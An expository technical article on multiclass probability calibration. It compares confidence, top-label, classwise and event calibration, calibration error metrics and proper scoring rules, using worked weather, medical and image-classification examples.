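# Whether Calibrated Top Answers Imply Calibrated Probabilities for Every Outcome

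## What calibration means for a forecast over several outcomes

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the forecaster's stated probabilities imply. A weather forecaster is calibrated at 70 per cent if it rains on 70 per cent of the days with a 70 per cent forecast, and calibrated overall if the same holds for every other probability the forecaster uses. Meteorologists were the first to develop the idea. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table of 123 rain forecasts that Cleve Hallenbeck published in 1920. Fifteen of them put the chance of rain between 40 and 49 per cent. It rained on eight of those occasions, or 53 per cent, so the forecasts in that range were too low. The same check now applies to medical risk scores and to machine-learning classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs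 such as photographs or emails into categories and give each category a probability.

A forecast of rain or no rain needs only one number, because the chance of no rain is whatever remains. With three or more outcomes, the forecaster gives a list of probabilities that sum to one, called a forecast vector. Silva Filho and colleagues use the example of three species in a well-known data set of iris flowers. A classifier might give one flower a 70 per cent chance of being setosa, 10 per cent versicolor and 20 per cent virginica, written (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). Setosa is then the top answer, and 0.7 is the confidence. For the whole vector to be calibrated, 70 per cent of the flowers that receive exactly this vector should be setosa, 10 per cent versicolor and 20 per cent virginica.

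### Conditioning on the forecast

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, described the check for rain in its classic form. Take all the days on which the stated probability was close to some value, find the proportion of them on which rain fell, and plot that proportion against the stated value. A calibrated forecaster's plot is the diagonal. In symbols, with Y = 1 for rain and S for the stated probability, the requirement is

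P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s, for every value s that the forecaster uses.

Calibration conditions only on the forecast, so a calibration check pools all cases that received the same forecast, however different they are. In a small example from Silva Filho and colleagues, a classifier gives the vector (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) to six cases. One belongs to class 1, three to class 2 and two to class 3, so the observed frequencies are about (0.17, 0.50, 0.33) and the forecast is badly off. For two of the cases, the inputs make classes 1 and 2 equally likely and rule out class 3, while for the other four the inputs rule out class 1. The check does not use this difference because the classifier gave all six cases the same forecast.

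Calibration describes a population of forecasts, not a single one. Lane (2025) gives an example in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*. A single forecast of 0.7 cannot match its outcome, because it is off by 0.3 if the event happens and by 0.7 if it does not. But if the event happens for seven out of ten such forecasts, the forecast probability matches the observed frequency exactly.

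A person who receives a forecast naturally wants to know the probability for their own case. Dawid's *On Individual Risk* (2014) discusses the 87 per cent risk of breast cancer that Angelina Jolie made public. This was a frequency in a group, apparently taken from a genetics company's website, which gave it as the upper end of the range for people with a mutation in either of two genes. A narrower group, also matched on age or smoking, would probably give a different figure, and matching on enough traits would leave only one person and no frequency to count. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) concludes that nobody can measure an individual probability, but anyone with data can measure the average outcome in a large group and reject a model whose average prediction for that group is different.

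Calibration avoids the reference class problem, without solving it, by grouping cases according to the forecaster's own probabilities. As Dawid stressed in 1982, the forecasts are compared with what happened, so nobody has to believe in a "true" probability of rain for next Tuesday. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) points out that someone who knew the right reference class for each person could look up that person's probability and would not need calibration, and that without this knowledge, it remains unclear what a calibrated score means for the individual. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, accepts a more modest reading, in which calibrated predictions give the number of events that will occur but not which ones.

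### Calibrated and uninformative

Suppose it rains every second day. One forecaster gives a 50 per cent chance of rain every evening, while another says 100 per cent before each rainy day and 0 per cent before each dry one. Both are calibrated, as *On Individual Risk* observes, but only the second helps someone choose a dry day for a picnic. The first is a base-rate forecaster, who always states the long-run frequencies and ignores whatever distinguishes one case from another.

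Many other calibrated forecasters lie between these extremes. In *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019) prove that a forecaster is calibrated if it groups cases by any summary of the input and forecasts, for each case, the outcome frequencies of its group. This works because all the cases that share a forecast vector come from groups with exactly those frequencies, so pooling the groups leaves the frequencies unchanged.

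An invented record of 200 days shows how much calibrated forecasts can differ. Half the days fall in winter and half in summer, and half the days in each season have low air pressure. The four forecasters below differ only in which information they use.

| What the forecaster looks at | Forecast vectors (dry, rain, snow) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) every day |
| Season | winter (0.50, 0.30, 0.20); summer (0.70, 0.30, 0) |
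| Pressure | low (0.35, 0.50, 0.15); high (0.85, 0.10, 0.05) |
| Season and pressure | winter low (0.20, 0.50, 0.30); winter high (0.80, 0.10, 0.10); summer low (0.50, 0.50, 0); summer high (0.90, 0.10, 0) |

Each of these vectors matches the frequencies on the days when a forecaster issues it, so all four forecasters are perfectly calibrated. Yet on a low-pressure day in winter, they put the chance of snow at 10, 20, 15 and 30 per cent. Calibration alone gives no reason to prefer any of those numbers.

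The four differ in sharpness, which Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, define as the concentration of the forecast distributions. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so anyone can compute it before any outcomes are known. It is worthless on its own, because a forecaster who claims certainty every day is as sharp as possible but may be wrong every time. They advise maximising sharpness subject to calibration.

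Sharper forecasts can lead to better decisions. In Höltgen's umbrella example, carrying an umbrella on a day without rain incurs a loss of 1, and getting caught in the rain without one incurs a loss of 3, so it is better to carry one whenever the chance of rain is above 25 per cent. Apply this to the 200 days, counting snow as no rain. The base-rate forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain every day, so the client always carries an umbrella and loses 140 in total. The client of the forecaster who watches pressure carries one only on low-pressure days and loses 80 in total, 50 from carrying it on days without rain and 30 from getting caught in the rain ten times. Because the forecasts are calibrated, both clients could have calculated their totals in advance. The forecaster who looks at the season is also sharper than the base-rate forecaster, but the extra information concerns only snow,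 so the client's total loss is still 140.

### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the comparison into one number, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency. Stated probabilities seldom repeat exactly, so analysts usually sort similar ones into bins, compare the averages within each bin, and weight each gap by the number of cases behind it. Silva Filho and colleagues work through thirty cases with three classes. These are the classifier's probabilities for class 1 alone, in five bins of equal width:

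| Stated probability | Cases | Average stated | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 11 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| above 0.2, to 0.4 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| above 0.4, to 0.6 | 3 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| above 0.6, to 0.8 | 7 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| above 0.8, to 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The ECE is (11 × 0.08 + 7 × 0.08 + 3 × 0.24 + 7 × 0.48 + 2 × 0.05) / 30, or about 0.187. Roughly three fifths of it comes from the seven cases in the fourth bin, where the classifier gave class 1 an average probability of 77 per cent but class 1 was the right answer in only two cases.

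The measured calibration error depends on how the forecasts are binned. Suppose one bin holds equally many forecasts of 0.62, which come true 72 per cent of the time, and of 0.78, which come true 68 per cent of the time. Each forecast is off by ten points, but the average forecast and the overall frequency are both 0.70, so the bin's gap is zero. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that binning can hide opposite errors in this way. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) cites proofs that no method can reliably recover the unbinned error from data without further assumptions. It also shows that binned calibration is a weaker requirement and that its usual estimate is biased.

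A base-rate forecaster has an ECE of zero, so ranking forecasters by ECE alone would tie it with a forecaster who always knows the outcome.

### Scores that reward honest probabilities

Proper scoring rules deal with this by grading each forecast against its outcome, without bins. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced the oldest one in common use. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between each outcome's stated probability and what happened (1 for the outcome that occurred, 0 for the rest). If the flower with the forecast (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) is a setosa, the score is 0.3² + 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.14. Lower is better, and the worst possible score is 2. The log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. For the same flower it is −ln 0.7, about 0.36, and it would be infinite if the classifier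 had given setosa a probability of 0.

*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) defines a scoring rule as proper if forecasting the true distribution minimises the expected loss. Exaggerating therefore cannot improve a forecaster's expected score. If the true frequencies are (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), honest forecasts average a Brier score of 0.46, while forecasting setosa with certainty averages a worse 0.60. Ignoring evidence can also worsen the score. In Brier's example, ten rain forecasts score 0.19, compared with 0.42 for stating the base rate of 30 per cent each time.

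The log loss is proper for a whole probability vector, even though it scores each case only on the probability given to the class that occurred. If class 1 occurs, (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) get the same score. As Silva Filho and colleagues explain, the division of the remaining 20 per cent still matters over many cases, because the other classes also occur, and the loss then depends on the probability each of them received.

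Every proper score splits into a miscalibration term and a refinement term, which measures how mixed the outcomes remain among cases with the same forecast. Meteorologists and statisticians knew this for the Brier score, and Foster and Hart set it out for all proper rules. The six cases with the forecast (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) belong to a set of ten whose average Brier score is 0.71, of which 0.19 is miscalibration and 0.52 is refinement. Forecasting the base rates for all ten cases would have given a better score, 0.64, even though the classifier's forecasts separate the cases to some extent.

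The miscalibration part of the Brier score is zero for all four weather forecasters, whose scores are 0.54, 0.52, 0.435 and 0.41, in the order of the table. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) states the general rule behind that ordering, which is that among forecasters whose whole distributions are calibrated, a lower loss is the same thing as greater sharpness. Outside that group, the score mixes calibration with sharpness, so a good score does not show that a forecaster is calibrated. For example, a forecaster who watched the pressure but exaggerated the high-pressure vector to (0.95, 0.05, 0) would no longer be calibrated but would still score 0.44, much better than the calibrated base-rate forecaster.

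Recalibration means adjusting a trained model's probabilities, using held-out cases to measure how often each stated value comes true. For example, if it rains on only 20 per cent of the days when a forecaster says "30 per cent", a reader might take that forecast to mean 20 per cent. In the ten-case example, a perfect adjustment would remove the 0.19 and leave the 0.52. The binned ECE already contains a crude version of recalibration because, as *V-ECE* (2026) notes, the observed frequencies in the bins amount to a step-shaped correction of the forecasts.

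### Where to check a vector

With two outcomes, a check on the chance of rain is also a check on the chance of no rain. With more outcomes, one must choose which cases count as having had the same forecast and which probabilities to compare with what happened. One option is to look only at the largest probability and ask whether top answers given with 90 per cent confidence are correct 90 per cent of the time. Others are to check each outcome separately or to check the whole vector of probabilities together. Lane reports that the first check is the most common, and it is the only one available for classifiers that output only their top answer and its probability.

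Vaicenavicius and colleagues give an example of what a check on the largest entry leaves out. Two classifiers classify the same image from a vehicle's camera. Both give 0.9 to "no creature", but one gives the remaining 0.1 to "person" and the other gives it to "animal". Their largest entries are identical, but a car might need to respond quite differently to the two forecasts. Vaicenavicius and colleagues also construct a forecaster over three outcomes that passes the check on the largest entry and the check on each outcome separately, but whose full probability vectors are miscalibrated. If a forecaster's top answers are correct exactly as often as their confidence implies, what, if anything, follows about the other entries?

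## Calibration of the top answer

A top answer can be "correct as often as its confidence implies" in two senses, depending on whether the check pools different top answers. Write c for the top answer in a forecast vector, h for its confidence and Y for the outcome that occurs. Confidence calibration requires

P(Y = c | h = q) = q, for every confidence q that the forecaster uses.

Of all the diagnoses that a program makes with 60 per cent confidence, whether they name flu or measles, 60 per cent must be right. Top-label calibration requires this of each top answer separately:

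Let Y be the actual outcome, c the forecaster's top answer, and h the forecaster's confidence in that answer. The top answer is calibrated if P(Y = c | c = k, h = q) = q for every outcome k and every confidence q with which the forecaster names k.

Top-label calibration requires that, among diagnoses made with 60 per cent confidence, 60 per cent of the flu diagnoses and 60 per cent of the measles diagnoses are right. Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019) noted in a footnote to *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* that the common notion of calibration does not account for which class was predicted. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) proposed top-label calibration as the remedy in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*. They argue that a confidence is always reported with its answer, so a check should condition on both.

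### Clashing names

Papers on calibration use these names inconsistently. In *Hierarchies of Calibration*, Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026) complain of a "perplexing variety of names". They point out that Guo and colleagues called confidence calibration "perfect calibration" when they introduced it in 2017. Resin, Yang and Gneiting's own name for top-label calibration is "class-wise confidence calibration".

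More confusingly, many papers write "top-label calibration" when they mean confidence calibration. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *h-calibration*, treat the two names as synonyms and cite nine papers for the usage, including Gupta and Ramdas's own. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), a study of modern vision models, and *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) both define "top-label calibration" without conditioning on the answer. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) calls confidence calibration "top-label confidence calibration" and describes it as the most common notion in recent work, citing sixteen papers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), which deals with language models, uses the name "confidence calibration". The formula is the safest guide, because a requirement that conditions only on the confidence is confidence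 calibration, whatever the paper calls it.

### Errors that cancel

Gupta and Ramdas illustrate the difference with a patient who hears that they probably have a certain disease, with probability 0.6. There are two equally common kinds of patient, and the program gives each kind its own diagnosis:

| Patients | Share | Top answer | Confidence | How often correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind a | 0.5 | disease 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
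| Kind b | 0.5 | disease 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Overall, the diagnoses are right 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 60 per cent of the time, so the program is confidence calibrated. Yet 0.6 is the wrong figure for every patient, because those told "disease 1" have it only 20 per cent of the time and those told "disease 2" always have it. Confidence calibration guarantees only that, among all patients told they have a 60 per cent chance of the disease named to them, 60 per cent have that disease. A patient wants to know how often people given the same diagnosis have the disease.

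In another of Gupta and Ramdas's examples, a model gives a cancer a 95 per cent chance of being grade III, and the doctor suggests an invasive treatment. The doctor wants to know that only 5 per cent of such suggestions are mistaken. Confidence calibration ensures only that the error rate averages 5 per cent across all forecasts made with 95 per cent confidence, including those that name other grades, so the rate for grade III forecasts could be higher.

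Each requirement has its own expected calibration error. The confidence error is the average of |P(Y = c | h) − h| over all cases, and the top-label error is the average of |P(Y = c | c, h) − h|. For the patients, the confidence error is |0.6 − 0.6| = 0, and the top-label error is 0.5 × |0.2 − 0.6| + 0.5 × |1.0 − 0.6| = 0.4.

Pooling can hide errors in this way, but it cannot create them. Take all the forecasts with confidence q. Let w_k be the share of them whose top answer is k, and a_k the fraction of those that are correct. The pooled accuracy is the weighted average Σ w_k a_k. If the forecaster is top-label calibrated, every a_k equals q, and so does their average. Top-label calibration therefore implies confidence calibration. For a forecaster who is not calibrated,

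|Σ w_k (a_k − q)| ≤ Σ w_k |a_k − q|.

This is a case of Jensen's inequality: the absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values. The first is the gap that enters the confidence error at q, and the second is the gap that enters the top-label error. Averaging over q gives Gupta and Ramdas's result that the confidence error never exceeds the top-label error. The two errors are equal only if, at each confidence, the forecaster errs in the same direction for every top answer, as a classifier that is overconfident about every answer does. The confidence error is smaller when overconfidence in one answer offsets underconfidence in another at the same confidence.

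Gupta and Ramdas looked for such offsetting in a ResNet-50 image classifier. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and sorted its 10,000 test forecasts into ten bins by confidence. In the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, the average confidence was 0.545 and the accuracy was almost the same. Within that bin, however, the network was right only about 20 per cent of the time when it predicted class 1 and about 90 per cent of the time when it predicted class 8, which are nearly the same figures as in the patient example.

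Those two accuracies were probably calculated from very few photographs. Nearly 92 per cent of the forecasts fell in the highest bin, leaving some 800 for all the other bins, or about ten per class in each. The highest bin gives firmer evidence. Its overall gap was about 0.01, but its gap for forecasts of class 4, roughly 8 per cent of the test set, was about 0.05.

The top-label error was often two to three times the confidence error across four network designs and with 5 to 25 bins. Part of that ratio may be sampling noise, because chance deviations in small classes add to the top-label error but tend to cancel when the classes are pooled. The errors were also small in absolute terms. With 15 bins, the ResNet-50's top-label error was 0.025, and temperature scaling, a common form of recalibration, lowered it only to 0.022.

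### Two outcomes

Even with only two outcomes, where a single number fixes the whole forecast, confidence calibration is weaker than calibration of each outcome's probability or of the whole probability vector. Vaicenavicius and colleagues mistakenly wrote in 2019 that all three are equivalent in this case.

Suppose a forecaster gives (0.7, 0.3) for rain and no rain on half of all days, and (0.3, 0.7) on the other half. The top answer "rain" is right 60 per cent of the time, and the top answer "no rain" 80 per cent. Both answers have confidence 0.7 and together they are right 70 per cent of the time, so the forecaster is confidence calibrated. But it rains on 60 per cent of the days with a 70 per cent forecast and on 20 per cent of the days with a 30 per cent forecast, so the forecaster overstates the chance of rain by ten points in both cases.

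The confidence alone is too little information, because 0.7 could belong to either (0.7, 0.3) or (0.3, 0.7). Once the top answer is also given, "rain, 0.7" can only mean (0.7, 0.3). If it rains 70 per cent of the time after that forecast, it stays dry the other 30 per cent, and the whole vector is right. Top-label calibration is therefore enough for two outcomes. For this case, Resin and colleagues list confidence calibration as strictly weaker than calibration of the whole vector, and top-label calibration as equivalent to it.

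If a forecaster who says (0.5, 0.5) always breaks the tie the same way, the equivalence holds. Resin and colleagues instead count both tied outcomes as the top answer, with a combined probability of 1. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.5 every day then counts as calibrated on the top answer even if it always rains, so under their definition the equivalence holds only when there are no ties.

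Language models can show a pattern similar to the rain example. In *The Confidence Trap*, Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026) examined the probabilities that six fairly small open-weight models gave to male and female pronouns in sentences about people's occupations. They counted a choice as correct if it matched the gender stereotype that human annotators saw in the sentence, so the results measure agreement with the annotators. For Falcon3-7B on one set of sentences, the calibration error was 0.112 over all choices, 0.079 when the model preferred the male pronoun and 0.273 when it preferred the female one. Anyone relying on the pooled figure would have trusted the model's probabilities far too much when it preferred the female pronoun.

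Sabir and colleagues average the errors of the two groups with equal weight, even when a model rarely prefers one of the pronouns. Their average is therefore not the top-label error, and it can be lower than the pooled error. For Gemma-2-9B on another set of sentences, the average was 0.267 and the pooled error was 0.327.

### The other entries

With three outcomes, top-label calibration no longer guarantees calibrated probabilities for every outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for dry, rain and snow every day, and the actual frequencies are (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). The top answer is always "dry", with confidence 0.6, and it is right 60 per cent of the time, so the forecaster is top-label calibrated and therefore also confidence calibrated. Yet it snows three times as often as forecast and rains a third as often.

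More data or finer bins would not help, because neither definition depends on the other entries. Swapping the 0.3 and the 0.1 changes neither the top answer nor its confidence. But the swap would improve the forecaster's average Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule, from 0.62 to 0.54.

Widmann and colleagues give a medical example. A model that grades tumours from 1 to 4 might predict (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) for one tissue sample and (0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3) for another. A check on the top answer treats the two predictions alike, although the predicted chance of grade 3 or 4, which might call for more aggressive therapy, is 20 per cent for the first sample and 40 per cent for the second.

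A calibrated top answer may not be the most likely outcome. In an example from Resin and colleagues, a forecaster always gives three outcomes probabilities of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), while their actual frequencies are (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). Outcome 1 occurs 40 per cent of the time, as forecast, but outcome 2 is more common. Resin and colleagues therefore propose a separate requirement, modal calibration, under which each top answer should be the most frequent outcome in the cases where it is given.

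If a forecaster is top-label calibrated, another outcome can be more frequent than its top answer only when its confidence is below 0.5. An answer given with confidence above 0.5 is right more than half the time, so no other outcome can be more frequent in those cases. Confidence calibration does not guarantee this. Of the patients who are told "disease 1" with confidence 0.6, 80 per cent have something else, and they could all have the same other disease.

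*JUCAL* (2026) describes an "absurd" modification that exploits the freedom in the other entries. It replaces every top probability with the model's overall accuracy and gives the other classes random smaller probabilities. The top answers stay the same, so accuracy is unchanged and the confidence error drops to zero. But the forecasts no longer separate easy cases from hard ones, and the smaller probabilities are meaningless. Replacing each top probability with the model's accuracy when it gives that answer would also bring the top-label error to zero, provided those accuracies are high enough to keep the same answers on top.

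### How wrong the rest can be

A calibrated top answer limits the error in the other entries because it limits how much probability is left for them. The usual measure of this error is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities. Halving the sum avoids double counting, since any probability missing from one outcome must have been assigned to another. For the forecast (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the frequencies (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), the distance is (0 + 0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2, because the forecaster put 20 percentage points on rain that belonged on snow.

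Now take all the forecasts of a top-label calibrated forecaster that share the top answer k and the confidence q. Suppose for the moment that they all have the same vector p, and let r be the list of observed frequencies. Calibration makes r_k equal to q, so the other entries of p sum to 1 − q, and so do the other entries of r. The differences between them cannot add up to more than the two sums together, and therefore

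½ Σ |p_j − r_j| ≤ ½ [(1 − q) + (1 − q)] = 1 − q,

where the sum runs over every outcome j other than k. A forecast of (0.6, 0.4, 0) with frequencies (0.6, 0, 0.4) reaches the limit of 0.4.

The forecasts in such a group usually have different probabilities for the other outcomes. For a given vector k, the top answer is right a fraction r_k of the time, which may be more or less than q. The frequencies of the other outcomes then sum to 1 − r_k, so the misplacement among them is at most ½ [(1 − q) + (1 − r_k)]. Because the forecaster is top-label calibrated, r_k averages q over the whole group, and the average misplacement among the other outcomes is still at most 1 − q. If the forecaster is only confidence calibrated, the same limit holds for the average over all top answers with confidence q, but the misplacement for a single top answer can be larger.

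This limit leaves out any error in the top answer itself, which can also depend on the rest of the vector. Suppose a forecaster always names outcome 1 with confidence 0.9. In nine cases out of ten the vector is (0.9, 0.1, 0), and outcome 1 occurs. In the tenth the vector is (0.9, 0, 0.1), and outcome 2 occurs. The forecaster is top-label calibrated, yet the top answer is always wrong when the remaining 0.1 is on outcome 3. The misplacement among the other outcomes averages 0.1, exactly the limit. With the top answer's own error included, the total variation distance averages 0.19, the most possible at this confidence. At confidence q the maximum is 1 − q², which a forecaster reaches when the top answer is always right for some vectors and always wrong for the rest.

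At high confidence, little probability can be misplaced among the other outcomes, on average at most one percentage point when the calibrated confidence is 0.99. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) calls stronger notions of calibration "both difficult and useless" for uses that need only a single confidence value, such as withholding doubtful answers. But that one point can be the entire probability of a rare danger. If a car's camera system gives "no creature" 0.99, "animal" 0.01 and "person" 0, but the true frequencies for animal and person are swapped, then one in a hundred of these images contains a person, an outcome to which the system assigns zero probability.

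## Calibration of each outcome separately

The camera system with the swapped entries would fail a check on "person" alone, because it gives that outcome a probability of 0 and people nevertheless appear. Classwise calibration applies such a check to every outcome in turn. If f_k is the probability that the forecaster gives to outcome k, it requires

P(Y = k | f_k = s) = s, for every outcome k and every probability s that k receives.

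Calibration of each outcome separately requires that it snow on 10 per cent of all the days when a forecaster gave snow a 10 per cent chance, whatever the top answer was and however the forecaster divided the other 90 per cent. The forecaster who swapped the chances of rain and snow fails this check for both outcomes.

According to *Beyond temperature scaling* (Kull, Perello-Nieto and colleagues, 2019), Zadrozny and Elkan proposed in 2002 that the probabilities for each outcome be calibrated separately. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) calls the corresponding error "marginal calibration error" and treats the task as a set of yes-or-no problems, one for each outcome.

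### Adding up the errors

Each yes-or-no problem has its own expected calibration error. Kull and colleagues define the classwise error as the average over all L outcomes:

classwise ECE = (1/L) Σ_k Σ_b (n_bk / N) |y_bk − p_bk|.

Here N is the number of cases, and n_bk is the number whose probability for outcome k falls in bin b. The average stated probability in that bin is p_bk, and the observed frequency is y_bk. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues independently arrived at the same formula in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019).

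For the thirty cases of Silva Filho and colleagues, the errors for classes 1, 2 and 3 are 0.187, 0.147 and 0.202, so the classwise error, which is their average, is 0.179. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (Gruber and Buettner, 2022) adds up the errors instead, which would give 0.536 for the same forecasts. This difference makes published figures hard to compare. Kull and colleagues' formula takes an average, for example, but they report a classwise error of 0.186 for a network with ten classes. An average over ten classes can't exceed 0.2, and it would come close to that only if the network were nearly always certain and wrong, so the figure is plausible only as a sum.

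Kull and colleagues recalibrated that network on CIFAR-10 by temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's raw scores by the same number. The confidence error fell from 0.045 to 0.008, and a statistical test at the 1 per cent level did not reject confidence calibration. The same kind of test rejected classwise calibration, with a p-value below 0.0001. The probabilities for class 2 were off in the same direction in every bin, and those for class 4 were off in the opposite direction. Temperature scaling cannot correct both errors because it rescales all classes alike. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* mentions two other studies with a similar result, in which temperature scaling did better than a class-by-class adjustment on the top answer but worse on the classes taken separately.

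### Second and third answers

A doctor may care about the second or third diagnosis on a list without caring about the fiftieth. Gupta and Ramdas describe two requirements for the first K answers. Let c_r be the outcome with the r-th highest probability and h_r that probability. Top-K-confidence calibration requires

For every rank r from 1 to K and every probability q that occurs at that rank, when the predicted probability h_r is q, the outcome c_r at that rank occurs with probability q:

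P(Y = c_r | h_r = q) = q.

Second-ranked answers given with 30 per cent probability must be right 30 per cent of the time, and the same rule applies to lower-ranked answers at their stated probabilities. Top-K-label calibration requires this for each named outcome separately, so it also conditions on c_r, the outcome ranked r-th. When K = 1, the first requirement is confidence calibration and the second is top-label calibration.

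The probabilities of lower-ranked answers matter most when the top answer is often wrong. As Nixon and colleagues added wrong labels to their data, the trained networks became less confident, and their second and third answers were right more often. The calibration error of the top answer then indicated less reliably the calibration error across all the probabilities.

Even when K covers every rank, top-K-confidence calibration does not imply classwise calibration. In the earlier example with forecasts of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) for rain and no rain, the second answers are given 30 per cent and are right 30 per cent of the time overall, although every forecast of rain is too high. Top-K-label calibration at every rank does imply classwise calibration. For example, snow may rank second on some of the days when it is given 10 per cent and third on the others. If it snows on 10 per cent of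 the days at each rank, it snows on 10 per cent of all those days.

### Cat or dog

People often need the probability of a group of outcomes. In *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024) imagine someone who wants to know whether a picture shows an animal, when the only animal labels are cats and dogs. The natural estimate is the sum of the two probabilities, but they point out that this sum can be far from calibrated even if the forecaster is classwise calibrated.

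Event calibration rules this out. For every set T of outcomes, it requires

P(Y is in T | Σ f_j = s) = s, with the sum over all outcomes j in T.

Gopalan and colleagues call it subset calibration. Classwise calibration is the special case in which every set has one member.

The following example has four outcomes and four forecasts, each of which the forecaster issues for a quarter of all pictures.

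| Forecast | Stated (cat, dog, bird, fish) | True frequencies | "Cat or dog", stated | "Cat or dog", true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B | (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| C | (0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| D | (0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Every one of the sixteen stated probabilities is wrong by 0.1. Yet each outcome is calibrated, because each stated value occurs in two forecasts whose errors cancel:

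| Outcome and stated value | Forecasts with that value | True frequencies there | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 0.2 | A, C | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Cat 0.4 | B, D | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Dog 0.2 | A, D | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Dog 0.4 | B, C | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Bird 0.1 | B, D | 0, 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Bird 0.3 | A, C | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Fish 0.1 | B, C | 0, 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Fish 0.3 | A, D | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.3 |

The errors for cat and dog have the same sign in every forecast, so each forecast's probability for "cat or dog" is off by 0.2. These errors don't cancel when the pictures are grouped by that combined probability. Forecast A is the only one that gives 0.4, and B is the only one that gives 0.8. C and D both give 0.6, and both are too high. The calibration error for "cat or dog" is therefore 0.2, even though the calibration error for each animal alone is zero.

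An error of this size can make using the forecasts worse than ignoring them. Suppose someone guesses "cat or dog" for a picture if the stated sum is above one half, and "neither" otherwise. The guess is right for 40 per cent of the pictures with forecast A, all of those with B and 40 per cent of those with C or D, which averages 55 per cent. Guessing "cat or dog" every time would be right for 60 per cent, because cats and dogs make up that share of all pictures.

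A tester could easily miss the problem, because only "cat or dog" and its complement, "bird or fish", fail. The other pairs, "cat or bird", "cat or fish" and their complements, have exactly the right probability in all four forecasts.

Classwise calibration can hold without event calibration only when there are at least four outcomes. With three, the two are equivalent because every pair is the complement of a single outcome. For example, "rain or snow" is calibrated whenever "dry" is, because its probability is one minus that of "dry". Excluding the empty set and the full set, and counting a set and its complement once, L outcomes require 2^(L−1) − 1 separate checks. That is 7 for four outcomes, 511 for ten and about 6 × 10^29 for a hundred, so Gopalan and colleagues propose a relaxed version of event calibration that a computer can check efficiently.

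### Calibrated outcomes, miscalibrated top answers

Classwise calibration does not guarantee that the largest probability in each forecast is calibrated, as the cat-and-dog table shows. Forecast A has a confidence of 0.3, but its top answer, bird or fish, is right only 20 per cent of the time. The other three forecasts have a confidence of 0.4, and their top answers are right 50, 30 and 30 per cent of the time, or about 37 per cent overall. The two tied outcomes in A are equally frequent, as are those in B, so how the forecaster breaks the ties does not affect these figures. The confidence error is ¼ × 0.1 + ¾ × 0.033 = 0.05.

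Bird gets a probability of 0.3 in both forecasts A and C, but it occurs 20 per cent of the time after A and 40 per cent after C. The classwise check averages these two frequencies and gets 30 per cent, which matches the forecast probability. A check on top answers leaves out the 40 per cent that would offset the 20, because the top answer in C is dog.

Silva Filho and colleagues reach the same conclusion with only three outcomes and forty cases, ten for each forecast:

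| Stated | Cases of each class | Confidence | Top answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 4, 2, 4 | 0.4 | 4 of 10 |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0) | 5, 5, 0 | 0.6 | 5 of 10 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 3, 4, 3 | 0.4 | 3 of 10 |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 2, 7, 1 | 0.6 | 7 of 10 |

Each class is calibrated. The answers with confidence 0.6 are right 12 times out of 20, as they should be, but those with confidence 0.4 are right only 7 times out of 20, or 35 per cent. Because there are three outcomes, this classifier is also event calibrated. A classifier can therefore give calibrated probabilities for every possible event and still have a miscalibrated top answer.

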